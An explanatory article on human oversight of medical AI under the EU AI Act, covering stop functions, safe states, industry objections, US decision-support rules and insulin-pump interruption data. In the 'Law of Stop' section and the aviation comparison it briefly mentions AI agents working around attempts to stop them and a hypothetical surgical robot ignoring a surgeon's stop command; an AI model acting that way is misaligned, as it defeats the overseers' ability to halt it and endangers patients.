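# Human oversight of medical AI: stop functions, mobile apps and expert override

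## What human oversight of medical AI is and why the stop button is disputed

Human oversight of medical AI consists of the arrangements that let a person monitor an artificial intelligence system used in health care, understand its output and intervene when something goes wrong. Hospitals and patients use such systems to analyse scans, adjust drug doses, assess symptoms and write orders. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that classifies AI systems by risk, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the legal idea in similar terms.

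The overseer is whoever has the job of monitoring the system and intervening, such as a radiologist, a nurse, a patient or a patient's parent. The AI Act defines two other parties in *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name; in medicine this is usually the device manufacturer. A deployer, such as a hospital, uses an AI system under its own authority. Someone who uses a health app at home to check their own symptoms is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional activity. A system can therefore have an overseer, in the ordinary sense of a person who could notice a fault and act on it, but no deployer.

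The overseer and the system interact through the human-machine interface, which consists of displays, alarms and controls. Even with a good interface, overseers may not stop the system when they should, because people tend to accept a machine's output without sufficient checking. This tendency is called automation bias.

### Four acts that pass for "stopping"

Talk of a stop button tends to run together four acts that differ in how much they interrupt and for whom.

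Overriding a system means disregarding, changing or reversing one of its outputs while the system keeps running. For example, a radiologist who deletes a false tumour marking overrides the software, which then processes the next scan as usual.

Pausing suspends a process that somebody means to resume. A pharmacist might hold a queue of computer-drafted prescriptions for an hour while checking an odd dose. Pauses are awkward because someone has to remember to restart the process, and the patient's condition may have changed in the meantime.

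Stopping a device ends its operation, usually for one patient, until someone deliberately restarts it. A stop function is any control or procedure that interrupts a system's operation, including a pause control, so a designer has to say whether a given button stops or pauses the device. *Article 14* of the Act, as the European Commission publishes it, requires that the overseer of a high-risk system be able to override an output and, as a separately listed ability, to interrupt the system.

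Withdrawing a system from a whole hospital removes it from every ward at once. Managers and the IT department normally make that decision, not the person at the bedside, and staff then need another way to do the same work that day. "Withdrawal" has a different meaning in the legal definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, where it means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain off the market. "Recall" covers measures to get a system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable its use. A hospital that switches off a system it no longer trusts produces much the same local effect as a recall, but it can make that decision itself and only for its own wards.

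### What a stop would mean for four kinds of system

How dangerous any of these acts is depends on what the system was doing for the patient when it ceased.

Some medical AI software analyses images and advises a clinician. *Exemplary application of the EU AI Act to medical device use cases* (2024), a letter with appendices from the German digital health association SVDGV, describes four products, including a program made by the company CADS that outlines the bones of the skull on a scan and detects tumours and fractures. If such a program stops, a clinician can still read the scan unaided, and no treatment depends on the software from minute to minute. Delay could still hurt somebody, particularly in a department that has arranged its staffing around the program. An unfinished result could also cause harm, because a scan with half its fractures marked looks much like a scan with all of them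 marked.

A closed-loop device measures a bodily variable and adjusts treatment automatically in response. In automated insulin delivery for people with diabetes, a sensor measures glucose, a control algorithm calculates how much insulin to give, and a pump delivers it. "Stop" is ambiguous for this device. It can mean stopping only the algorithm, in which case the pump can enter a fallback mode for when automatic control ends, such as a fixed preset dose. It can also mean stopping the pump, which leaves the patient without insulin. Stopping the pump can help or harm the patient, depending on their glucose at the time. A person with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes little or no insulin, can become dangerously ill within hours if nothing replaces it, but when the algorithm has been giving too much, stopping delivery may be what the patient needs.

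An interruption hazard is a possible source of harm that arises because the system has stopped or paused. Time to harm is the time between the interruption and injury to the patient if nothing replaces the lost function. A safe state is a condition in which a stopped or degraded system poses no unacceptable risk to the patient. The definition includes "unacceptable" because the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, which is rarely zero for a sick person, whether the system is running or stopped.

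A patient who uses an app alone can already stop it, in a sense, by closing it. The Ada Health app, another of the products in the SVDGV appendices, asks users about their symptoms, suggests possible causes and recommends a level of care. A user who closes it loses advice, perhaps the advice to go to an emergency department, but no drug is withdrawn and no machine is switched off. It is harder to know when to close the app, because a user with no medical training may be unable to tell a bad recommendation from a good one. The provider might also disable the app remotely, which would stop it for all users, including those in the middle of an assessment.

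The last kind of system prepares or carries out clinical orders. An annex to the *Stakeholder joint statement on access to innovative healthcare* (2023), issued by a group of European health organisations, describes "virtual scribes" that transcribe a consultation and can also write prescriptions, order tests and arrange follow-up appointments. For these systems, the meaning of "stop" depends on whether the order has been sent. While the order is a draft, the clinician can discard it. Once the software has sent it to a pharmacy or laboratory, switching off the software does not cancel the order, and somebody has to cancel it there. A badly timed stop may also leave a task half done. If a system replacing one drug with another halted after cancelling the old prescription but before placing the new one, the record would show the patient on neither drug.

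### Where the dispute began

The dispute over stopping medical AI began before the AI Act became law. In September 2022, while the Act was still a proposal, the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee adopted an opinion that favoured fitting human oversight to the context. MedTech Europe (2022), the European trade association of the medical technology industry, welcomed the opinion and added that human intervention can in certain circumstances impair a device's functioning and affect the patient's well-being. In December, its *Key messages on the proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules* (2022) stated that oversight "must not become undue human interference", because excessive intervention could make some devices malfunction and upset their benefit-risk ratio. Manufacturers already have to demonstrate that ratio under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation and its counterpart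 for laboratory tests.

MedTech Europe also wrote in its September release that AI in medical technology traditionally assists a licensed professional, who has the final say before anyone acts. If a device works that way, it is not obvious why interrupting it would harm the patient, beyond the delay. The warning makes more sense for devices that act on the body themselves, but the association did not say which devices it meant.

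The *Stakeholder joint statement* of 14 June 2023 brought the stop button into the argument. It was addressed to the negotiators who were about to settle the Act's final wording. Its signatories asked for "balanced" oversight, by overseers with enough AI literacy, support and authority to do the job and a sufficient understanding of the system's capacities and limits. They called this imperative so that patients' safety would not suffer under "the absolute requirement, such as prompting a stop button". They feared that requiring a person to be able to halt the system at all times could harm the patients the rule is meant to protect.

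ESR, the European Society of Radiology, listed the signatories when it announced its own signature. There were eleven:

- from industry, MedTech Europe and COCIR, which represents makers of imaging equipment and health IT;
- from digital health networks, the Digital Health Society and ECHAlliance;
- from the professions, ESR, the European Association of Urology, the European Federation of Nurses Associations, the European Specialist Nurses Organisation and the Federation of European Academies of Medicine;
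- from hospital management, the European Hospital Management Association;
- from patients, Lung Cancer Europe.

The signatories had different interests. Manufacturers would have to build whatever controls the Act required and prove that they worked, clinicians and hospitals would have to use them, and patients would be affected by the results. This range of signatories gives the statement more weight than a trade association's paper would have had. Still, its wording on human interference and the benefit-risk ratio closely follows what MedTech Europe had published six months earlier, which suggests that this part came from industry. According to a footnote, the opinions are not necessarily those of the signing organisations' members.

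The statement is weak evidence. The signatories attributed the point about excessive interference to the two device regulations but cited no provision of either, and they described no case in which a stop had made a device dangerous or harmed a patient. The annex lists benefits: smartwatches that detect signs of heart failure, lower radiation doses in scans, the virtual scribes, and robot hands for surgery. A sudden halt looks most obviously hazardous for the surgical robot, which the annex mentions only as a way to reduce human error.

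### The German letter of June 2024

A year later the complaint had become more specific. On 11 June 2024 the Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung (SVDGV) wrote to the German economics ministry, copying the health ministry, to follow up a meeting the economics ministry had held with interested parties in March. Ada Health, CADS, Carl Zeiss Meditec and Siemens Healthineers supplied worked examples of how the Act would apply to their products.

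Much of SVDGV's comment on Article 14, the Act's provision on human oversight, consisted of questions, followed by two objections. SVDGV asked whether the article requires a person to oversee each individual use of a system. It also asked whether, when software analyses images before any expert can open the patient's file, oversight should happen during the analysis or once the results are ready for review. Finally, it asked whether the duty is already met if an expert can review the results.

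One objection is that "certain interruptions of the technical processes" might have unintended results and themselves pose a security risk. (The German word *Sicherheit* covers both safety and security, so the association may well have meant safety.) The other is that typical implementations of an AI system, "for instance as a mobile app", do not allow for human-machine interface tools operated by experts, since a patient's phone has no control panel for a professional to use.

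Anisa Idris signed the letter as a member of SVDGV's board. The appendix on the Ada app lists Idris as vice president for market access and health policy at Ada Health, so the person who signed the objection about mobile apps held a senior position at a company that sells one. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, describes SVDGV as a trade association financed by membership fees. It had 179 members in April 2024, of which 170 were companies or other organisations, and reported spending between 180,001 and 190,000 euros on lobbying in 2023. The objections need support from other sources because they came from parties who would save money and effort if regulators accepted them. That doesn't make them wrong, and manufacturers know better than most people what happens inside a device when a process is interrupted.

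SVDGV's letter gives no example of a harmful interruption, and none of the four products appended to it is a closed-loop device. Three analyse medical images and the fourth is the Ada app. The claim about interruption may be true of an insulin system but false of a program that outlines bones, so it has to be tested for each device by asking what function the patient loses, how soon harm could follow and whether a fallback mode can cover the gap. The adopted Act refers to a procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state", which would answer the objection wherever such a state exists. The legal text cannot establish whether every device has one, because that depends on engineering and medicine.

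The objection about apps could mean that a phone cannot physically carry suitable alarms and controls, or that it can but no trained person is there to respond to them. Both versions assume that the law requires the overseer to be an expert. A manufacturer could be right that no trained person is there but wrong about what a phone can do.

Other doctors' and hospital organisations have since taken the opposite side in the wider dispute over the Act. In March 2026 Ole Johan Bakke, president of the Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), warned in *European Doctors call on the EU to maintain medical devices* (2026) that essential safeguards, including human oversight, were at risk of being removed. In July the committee joined hospital, pharmacists', consumer and digital rights organisations in an open letter, *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), opposing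 a European Commission proposal to take medical devices out of the Act's scope. The signatories argued that the device regulations "were not designed to regulate AI" and offer no comparable protection, and that patients would lose safeguards including human oversight with protection against automation bias. They defended the oversight requirement as a whole but did not discuss what happens to a patient when someone uses the stop function.

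## What the law requires and who must be able to intervene

Article 14 covers only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include most medical AI. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a law firm's note, explains the test in Article 6(1). A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws in the Act's Annex I, and if that law requires an independent body, called a notified body, to assess the product before sale. Annex I includes both device regulations, and most medical AI software needs a notified body's assessment. Only a narrow group of devices, such as some in the lowest risk class, may fall outside the rule. The Ada Health app is in class IIa, one step above the lowest, so it counts as high-risk even though only the user is present.

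In its appendix to SVDGV's letter, Carl Zeiss Meditec pointed to another possible exemption from high-risk classification. Article 6(3) exempts a system that only improves the result of a completed human activity, and the company suggested that a manufacturer could describe diagnostic software in those terms. This argument fails for most medical devices because the exemption applies only to uses listed in Annex III, and medical devices usually become high-risk through Article 6(1).

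### Article 14, clause by clause

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, with "appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be "natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies. The paragraph does not require them to be doctors or technical experts, so it does not support SVDGV's assumption that oversight tools must be for experts. Article 26 does require a deployer, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, found that none of the Act's drafts specified which qualifications an overseer needs, and the final text does not specify them either.

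Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A control that makes the patient less safe works against that aim, so the manufacturers' complaint about harmful interruptions has some legal basis.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. A pump that automatically doses a sleeping patient needs more oversight than a program that outlines bones for a surgeon. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A hospital's written procedure can therefore count as an oversight measure. When someone uses an app on a private phone, no hospital is involved to follow a procedure, so oversight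 depends on what the provider has built in.

Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system informs or advises someone who then decides;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
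- (d) decline to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It has no direct bearing on medical devices, but it helps to interpret the rest of the article. With some exceptions for policing and border control, it forbids a deployer to act on an identification until two people have separately verified it. No other part of the article requires human confirmation of each result. A clinician must be able to reject any output of a medical system, but Article 14 does not require anyone to check every output. The answer to SVDGV's question about whether a person has to oversee each individual use is therefore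 probably no.

### Whether every device needs a button

The text allows "a similar procedure" in place of a literal button, such as a menu command, a switch to manual control or a step that goes ahead only when someone approves it. The system must halt in a safe state, so a button would not satisfy the clause if pressing it left the patient in danger.

The words "as appropriate and proportionate" also weaken the duty. The European Commission omits them from its summary above the article on its website, where it writes that humans "must be able to monitor, interpret, and override the system". The summary has no legal force. Under the binding text, the provider must give the overseer each ability to the extent that it suits the device and is proportionate to the risk.

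A manufacturer would find it hard to go further and argue successfully that no stop function at all is appropriate for its device, although the wording allows that reading. The manufacturer would have to show that the device has no safe state to halt in, which would be impossible for an insulin system with a fallback mode. It would also still have to give the overseer some way to intervene, because point (e) lists intervention and interruption as alternatives and "appropriate" does not obviously excuse a provider from both. No court has ruled on this, and none is likely to soon, because the article does not yet apply to medical devices.

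The Act does not define "safe state", so a provider has to work out what condition would qualify for each device and defend that choice to the notified body. This is a much larger task than fitting a stop button, and it is most of what point (e) requires in practice.

### The exception that Parliament proposed

The Commission's 2021 proposal mentioned a stop button or similar procedure but no safe state. The European Parliament added the safe state in the negotiating position it adopted on 14 June 2023, the same day that the health organisations issued their joint statement against an absolute stop requirement. Parliament also added an exception, quoted by Laux, under which humans should not interfere where this "increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance". Its draft also required overseers to have AI literacy, support and authority, which the joint statement requested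 in nearly the same words.

The final Act kept the safe state and dropped the exception. The negotiators may have rejected the manufacturers' argument, or they may have thought the exception superfluous once a halt had to be safe and the whole duty had to be proportionate. No recital settles the matter. A provider can still object to a stop that increases risk, by relying on paragraph 2 and the safe-state wording, but it can no longer object merely because a stop would reduce performance. That part of the exception would have negated most of the rule, since a stopped system does not perform at all.

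Laux's article draws a comparison with aviation, where some aircraft makers use "hard automation", in which the flight system can overrule the pilot to prevent a human error, and others use "soft automation", which the pilot can always override. Laux thought hard automation was more difficult to reconcile with Article 14 but might be compatible for some steps in a chain of decisions, especially if Parliament's exception became law. Even without the exception, a manufacturer could design a surgical robot to withdraw its instrument before halting, because the delay lets the robot reach a safe state. A robot that ignored the surgeon's stop command because its own technique was statistically better would be much harder to defend.

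### What Zeiss, CADS and Siemens asked

The companies behind the SVDGV letter wanted to know how these clauses apply to software that analyses images.

Zeiss described a program that divides a magnetic resonance scan of the head into brain areas and measures their volumes. It runs on a separate computer in the radiology department, fetches scans from the image archive and returns a report, ideally before the radiologist opens the patient's file. Zeiss asked whether someone must oversee the calculation or only the result, a question SVDGV repeated in its letter.

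Most of the oversight comes from reviewing the result. Laux distinguishes overseers who can still change a decision from those who audit or correct it afterwards. Zeiss's radiologist is the first kind, because the decision that matters to the patient is the diagnosis, which the radiologist makes after the computer has finished. Having someone watch the calculation does not benefit the patient. But the system is "in use" while it calculates, and point (a) includes monitoring for faults. A proportionate design would report failed or incomplete runs and let staff cancel a job that has gone wrong, such as one working on the wrong patient's scan, without requiring anyone to watch the calculation.

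CADS asked whether it is enough that someone can review the output manually before the next step begins. Its software marks tumours and fractures, proposes how to reposition broken bone, and designs implants and cutting guides. CADS said that a technical specialist in surgical planning and the responsible doctor always review the output. It concluded that such a system never harms the patient's health, because no patient receives an "undiscussed treatment".

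A review step of this kind satisfies points (d) and (e) fairly well, because the process stops before anyone has cut bone if the reviewer withholds approval. But the company's conclusion about harm does not follow. Two specialists can discuss a plan and both accept its mistake, and point (b) singles out systems that advise human decision-makers because people over-rely on them. A reviewer may also miss a tumour that the software did not mark. In addition, specialists always review the output in CADS's description, but in its question they are only able to. Software that lets a hurried user click past the review offers much weaker protection.

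Siemens Healthineers argued that the required level of oversight, "particularly the possibility to interrupt through a 'stop' button", has to be decided for the medical device as a whole, based on its intended purpose and users. Its example was AI-Rad Companion (Pulmonary), which measures the lungs, detects nodules and compares them with earlier scans. The AI is only one component of the product, which also contains ordinary software.

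Siemens is right that the safe state has to be a state of the whole device, because the patient is exposed to the whole device. But Article 14 gives the overseer power over the AI system, and stopping an insulin system's algorithm is not the same as stopping its pump. A manufacturer may therefore need separate controls for the AI and the machine, rather than one control for the whole device.

Siemens also noted that the Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, whereas the AI Act requires them to reduce risks as far as technically feasible and has no concept of clinical benefit. If stopping a system deprives a patient of treatment, that loss clearly counts against stopping under the Regulation, but under the AI Act the manufacturer can count this loss only as a risk to health.

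Ada Health asked whether providers should in theory be able to monitor and correct every symptom assessment. Article 14 does not require this, for the reason paragraph 5 suggests. The company also proposed that a device that has passed its third-party assessment should automatically count as complying with the first three paragraphs. That would be circular, because Article 43(3), which Zeiss quotes in its appendix, makes the AI Act's requirements part of that assessment. The notified body therefore has to examine human oversight before its certificate can be evidence of compliance, and a certificate issued under device law alone cannot show that it did so.

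### Guidance and technical standards

SVDGV's members mostly asked for guidance, and some has appeared. In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group, which is made up of national device authorities, and the EU's AI Board published MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers on how the AI Act and the device regulations fit together. It treats the two as complementary and lets manufacturers combine the documentation in one file. A manufacturer can therefore analyse a stop function in the same risk file as the rest of the device, much as Siemens wanted. The guidance is not binding, predates the 2026 amendments and does not specify what a safe state would be for particular kinds of device.

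Technical standards could supply that detail. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised European standard in its Official Journal, a product that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. In May 2023, as Laux reports, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards that "specify measures and procedures for human oversight". They included oversight, logging and transparency in a draft, prEN 18229-1. A draft creates no presumption, so a manufacturer relying on it must still argue that its product meets Article 14 itself. The standard is also meant for AI in every sector and is unlikely to cover how soon a patient comes to harm after a pump stops.

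By August 2023, the AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization had published 20 documents, and Laux found that none explained how to make oversight effective. One technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24368, called for "a qualified human in the loop" to authorise automated decisions in high-risk systems. Taken literally, this would make automated insulin delivery impossible, because the system adjusts the dose while its user sleeps. Article 14 is more flexible because it requires the ability to intervene but not prior authorisation.

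### The American test for decision support

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a device. Federal law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional rather than a patient. It must also let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA interprets these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026. The agency is wary of exempting software for urgent decisions, because the clinician may not have time for an independent review.

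None of the four products in SVDGV's letter would qualify for the exemption, because three analyse images and the fourth, Ada, is used by patients. The exemption suits a program that compares a patient's record with a treatment guideline and shows the doctor the relevant passage.

The American condition is stricter than Article 14 in one respect, because independent review requires access to the reasons or evidence behind a recommendation. Under point (c), an overseer must be able to interpret an output correctly, and a radiologist can interpret "nodule, 8 millimetres" without knowing why the software marked the spot. A doctor who has the reasons or evidence is better placed to override the software. However, the condition does not address stopping, and it fits only software that waits for a clinician to act, since a device that acts on the body by itself gives no recommendation to review.

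### When Article 14 will apply to medical devices

Article 14 is in force but does not yet bind the makers of medical devices. It was due to apply to products under Annex I from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act from July 2026, moved that date to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks the passages that the omnibus changed, and Article 14 is not among them, so manufacturers have more time to meet the same requirements.

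The omnibus negotiations nearly produced a bigger change. According to MedTech Europe, the Commission proposed postponing the requirements until standards and guidance were ready, but still applying the Act directly. Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into the laws for each product sector, which would have given manufacturers a single route to compliance. The Council, which represents the member states, insisted on parallel duties under the AI Act and the device regulations, and its position prevailed.

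The Commission's separate proposal of 16 December 2025 to reform the device regulations, COM(2025) 1023, could still undo that outcome. *Medical devices*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), traces the reform to an evaluation that found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks in the current rules. The proposal would also amend the AI Act, according to its title on a cover note from the European Economic and Social Committee (2026). The device regulations would move to another section of the Act's Annex I, and most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, would no longer apply directly to medical devices. The Commission would have to bring them in through later rules under device law.

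Manufacturers can point to real duplication. Siemens gave the example of an update that improves its software's detection of lung nodules. If the company had planned the change when the product was first assessed, the AI Act would arguably require no new assessment, while the device regulation arguably would. Zeiss feared having to print the numbers of two notified bodies on one product. Neither example involves human oversight. The companies asked what the wording of Article 14 means and how it fits existing device assessments, but they identified no device rule that contradicts it. Their evidence supports merging the paperwork more than it supports removing the oversight duty.

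MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* maintained that the European Parliament's approach in the omnibus did not delete or weaken the requirements for medical devices. But according to Parliament's press release *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, members argued in March 2026 that obligations under the AI Act "can be less stringent" for products that sector laws already regulate, and that the Commission should fill any gaps by updating those laws. Protection would then depend on how well and how soon the Commission did so.

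Like the doctors' committee and its allies, Health Action International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, opposes removal. Its brief *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argues that separate regimes could produce inconsistent standards and legal uncertainty, and that this uncertainty could undermine trust and delay the adoption of AI. Manufacturers make almost the same complaint about having to follow two laws at once.

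The opponents have a good case on the text of the law. The Medical Devices Regulation already requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error and to fit alarms to devices that monitor a patient's vital functions, but it has no general list of abilities like the one in Article 14(4) and does not mention automation bias. A careful manufacturer would probably cover much of this in its risk analysis anyway. But without Article 14 or an equivalent, a notified body would have no specific clause to cite against a manufacturer that had not.

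Parliament's public health committee approved its version of the reform on 3 December 2026. *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes this version as largely retaining the Commission's proposal. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from such checks. Its protest suggests that the committee kept at least part of the AI exemption. The vote does not change the law, because Parliament and the Council must both approve the proposal, and the Council defended direct application only months ago. A company developing a device for sale after August 2028 cannot safely assume that Article 14 will not apply.

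### "The Law of Stop"

All of this law concentrates on the person who supervises. Of the five abilities in Article 14(4), four concern what the overseer knows, notices or decides, and only point (e) deals with the means of stopping. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that this imbalance is general. He contends that scholars of human oversight have studied the roles people play in automated decisions but have not treated the stop itself as something for law to design. Stopping is an institutional practice that requires more than a switch, because somebody has to settle what a control can interrupt, who may use it, what evidence justifies using it and whose knowledge counts.

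Perez begins with one of the simplest cases, the stop button on an escalator. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell on an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. Stopping a moving escalator for no reason can also injure the people on it, and both cases would formally satisfy point (e).

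Other systems are harder to stop. A chemical plant has to shut down in sequence, and halting one train affects the rest of the railway. AI agents, which carry out tasks through other software, may keep running in one place after someone stops them in another, and may even work around the attempt to stop them. These categories also fit medicine, although Perez does not apply them there. A closed-loop device is like the chemical plant because the order in which its sensor, algorithm and pump shut down affects the patient. Software that has already sent orders to a pharmacy and a laboratory is like the agents because the work it started there continues after it is stopped, although it does not work around attempts to stop it.

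Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 incidents, under a protocol fixed in advance, to find out how often people stop harmful AI. Roughly eighty percent of the 1,213 incidents kept in the analysis involved no stop. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional, such as authority to intervene, for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical capacity for physical harms and AI agents. These figures cover AI in general and do not give a rate for medical devices. Collections of incidents also tend to miss cases where somebody stopped a system before it hurt anyone, so the true share of failures to stop may be lower. Still, the result for physical harm suggests that makers of devices that act on the body should consider whether the stop control works as well as who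 has permission to use it.

Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully covered how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve afterwards and when operation may resume. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an AI agent at every point where it can be halted, along with safeguards for when the stop fails.

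The criticism is partly unfair to medical law. Device manufacturers must already analyse foreseeable hazards, including dangerous interruptions, so Article 14 is not the only protection against them. But Perez is right that Article 14 provides for stopping a system and has no rule for restarting it. If a nurse stops an infusion system at night, the article leaves it to the manufacturer and the hospital to decide whether the nurse may restart it, what the nurse must check first, and who treats the patient in the meantime.

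## Working out what a stop would do to the patient

Whether a nurse should stop an infusion depends on what the drug is doing for the patient and how long the patient can go without it. The manufacturer has to work this out in advance, separately for each function of the device. In an automated insulin system, for example, the sensor, algorithm, pump or alarms can stop while the rest continue.

The manufacturer needs to answer five questions about each function:

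1. What does the patient lose when it stops?
2. How soon does harm follow if nothing replaces it?
3. Who will notice that it has stopped, and how?
4. Who can replace it, and do they have the equipment and training?
5. Could anyone mistake a partial result for a complete one?

The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), addresses many of the same issues for closed-loop devices. The agency recommends that manufacturers analyse what happens when a sensor, a pump or the communication between them fails. If the device relies on a person to take over, manufacturers should consider that person's reaction time, access to the controls and training.

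The guidance also describes how a closed-loop device can hold a patient's blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug, so the low-pressure alarm never sounds and nobody notices that the patient is getting worse. If the device then stops, the patient loses the drug just as staff first discover how much of it the patient needed.

### The time condition

A stop is tolerable only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to restore or replace the function < time to harm.

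The interruption starts when the function stops, which may be long before an alarm sounds. It ends when the replacement takes effect in the patient's body, which may be some time after somebody restarts the machine or gives an injection.

A deliberate stop takes almost no time to detect, because whoever pressed the button knows that the device has stopped. The next shift or a parent in another room may not know. Unplanned interruptions are harder to manage because the person who has to act may not know that anything has happened.

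### When an insulin pump stops

Many people who inject insulin take a long-acting dose that works all day. A pump instead delivers small amounts of rapid-acting insulin around the clock, and its users usually take no long-acting insulin, according to the British hospital guideline *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*. When delivery stops, the insulin under the skin runs out within hours. Glucose builds up in the blood because the liver releases more of it and the muscles absorb less. The body also starts to break down fat, which the liver turns into acids called ketones. If these keep accumulating, the patient develops diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal.

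*Time to Moderate and Severe Hyperglycemia and Ketonemia Following an Insulin Pump* (Klonoff, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) brings together eight studies in which researchers stopped the pumps of people with type 1 diabetes for at least an hour. After the first hour, glucose rose by an average of 37 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) an hour and ketones by 0.20 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) an hour. The table gives the average time to each level the paper classes as moderate or severe.

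| Level reached after the pump stops | Average time |
|---|---|
| Glucose 300 mg/dL (moderate) | 5.8 hours |
| Glucose 400 mg/dL (severe) | 8.5 hours |
| Ketones 1.6 mmol/L (moderate) | 8.0 hours |
| Ketones 3.0 mmol/L (severe) | 14.2 hours |

Many patients deteriorate faster than average, so averages are a poor guide to safety. Klonoff and colleagues also simulated 100 adults, and glucose reached 300 mg/dL after 9.25 hours in those whose glucose rose little, but after 4.75 hours in those with a large rise. In *The degree/rapidity of the metabolic deterioration*, Castillo, Scheen and Lefebvre (1996) stopped the pumps of fifteen patients from eleven at night until five in the morning and found that the speed of deterioration depended on the patient's glucose level at the time. In children, ketones may develop within four to six hours, according to the review *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children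 and Adolescents*.

Clinical advice allows much less time. UW Medicine's patient leaflet *Insulin Pumps and Diabetic Ketoacidosis (DKA)* lists a pump disconnected for more than one to two hours as a risk. *Diabetes and technology*, an article for general physicians, recommends giving another form of insulin within an hour of stopping the pump. This advice is consistent with the measurements, because patients need time to notice the problem and replacement insulin needs time to work.

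### Who notices, and when

Most pumps detect a blockage from rising pressure in the tubing, which builds slowly when the pump delivers little insulin. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Current Tubeless Pumps for Continuous Subcutaneous Insulin Infusion*, Ziegler, Oliver and colleagues (2021) blocked two models in the laboratory and timed their alarms. The next table applies the time condition to their results. It uses 8.0 hours, the average time for ketones to become moderately raised, as the time to harm, and assumes that the user needs an hour and a half to decide what to do and get replacement insulin working. The last row is for a glucose sensor set to alert at 250 mg/dL, which glucose would reach about four and a half hours after the stop at the average rate of rise.

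| Warning | Time to detect | Total time | Under 8 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accu-Chek Solo pump alarm, 1 unit an hour | 2 h 57 min | 4 h 27 min | Yes |
| A6 TouchCare pump alarm, 1 unit an hour | 7 h 26 min | 8 h 56 min | No |
| Accu-Chek Solo pump alarm, 0.1 units an hour | 35 h 11 min | 36 h 41 min | No |
| A6 TouchCare pump alarm, 0.1 units an hour | No alarm in 72 h | More than 72 h | No |
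| Glucose alert at 250 mg/dL | About 4 h 30 min | About 6 h | Yes |

The low delivery rate is typical of very small children, who may also be harmed sooner when delivery stops. The blockage alarm is practically useless for them, so their safety depends on the glucose sensor and an adult who responds to it.

Users seem to know this. T1D Exchange, an American type 1 diabetes research organisation, surveyed 248 adults in the summer of 2025. Up to 89 percent of pump users had experienced unexplained glucose above 250 mg/dL, but only about 3 percent of those with more than one such episode had received a blockage alarm. Most relied on their glucose sensor to detect problems. Illness or a misjudged meal can also raise glucose, so the survey does not show that pumps missed 97 percent of blockages.

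A glucose sensor can also fail to give warning. In *Altered Patterns of Early Metabolic Decompensation in Type 1 Diabetes*, Patel, Van Name and colleagues (2017) stopped the insulin pumps of ten young adults at three in the morning for up to six hours, once before and once after treatment with canagliflozin, a drug that lowers glucose by passing it into the urine. Average glucose rose from 104 to 301 mg/dL before treatment, but only from 109 to 195 after it. Ketones rose by a similar amount both times. A patient taking the drug would therefore have approached ketoacidosis at about the usual speed without setting off an alert at 250 mg/dL.

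Measuring ketones directly avoids this problem if the patient does it in time. In the study *Ketosis Home Management in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes in Germany*, 77 percent of adolescents said they would use urine strips. But urine results run two to four hours behind blood levels, according to *Ketone Management with AID* (2025), T1D Exchange's slides for clinicians. That delay would use up the whole margin in the last row of the table.

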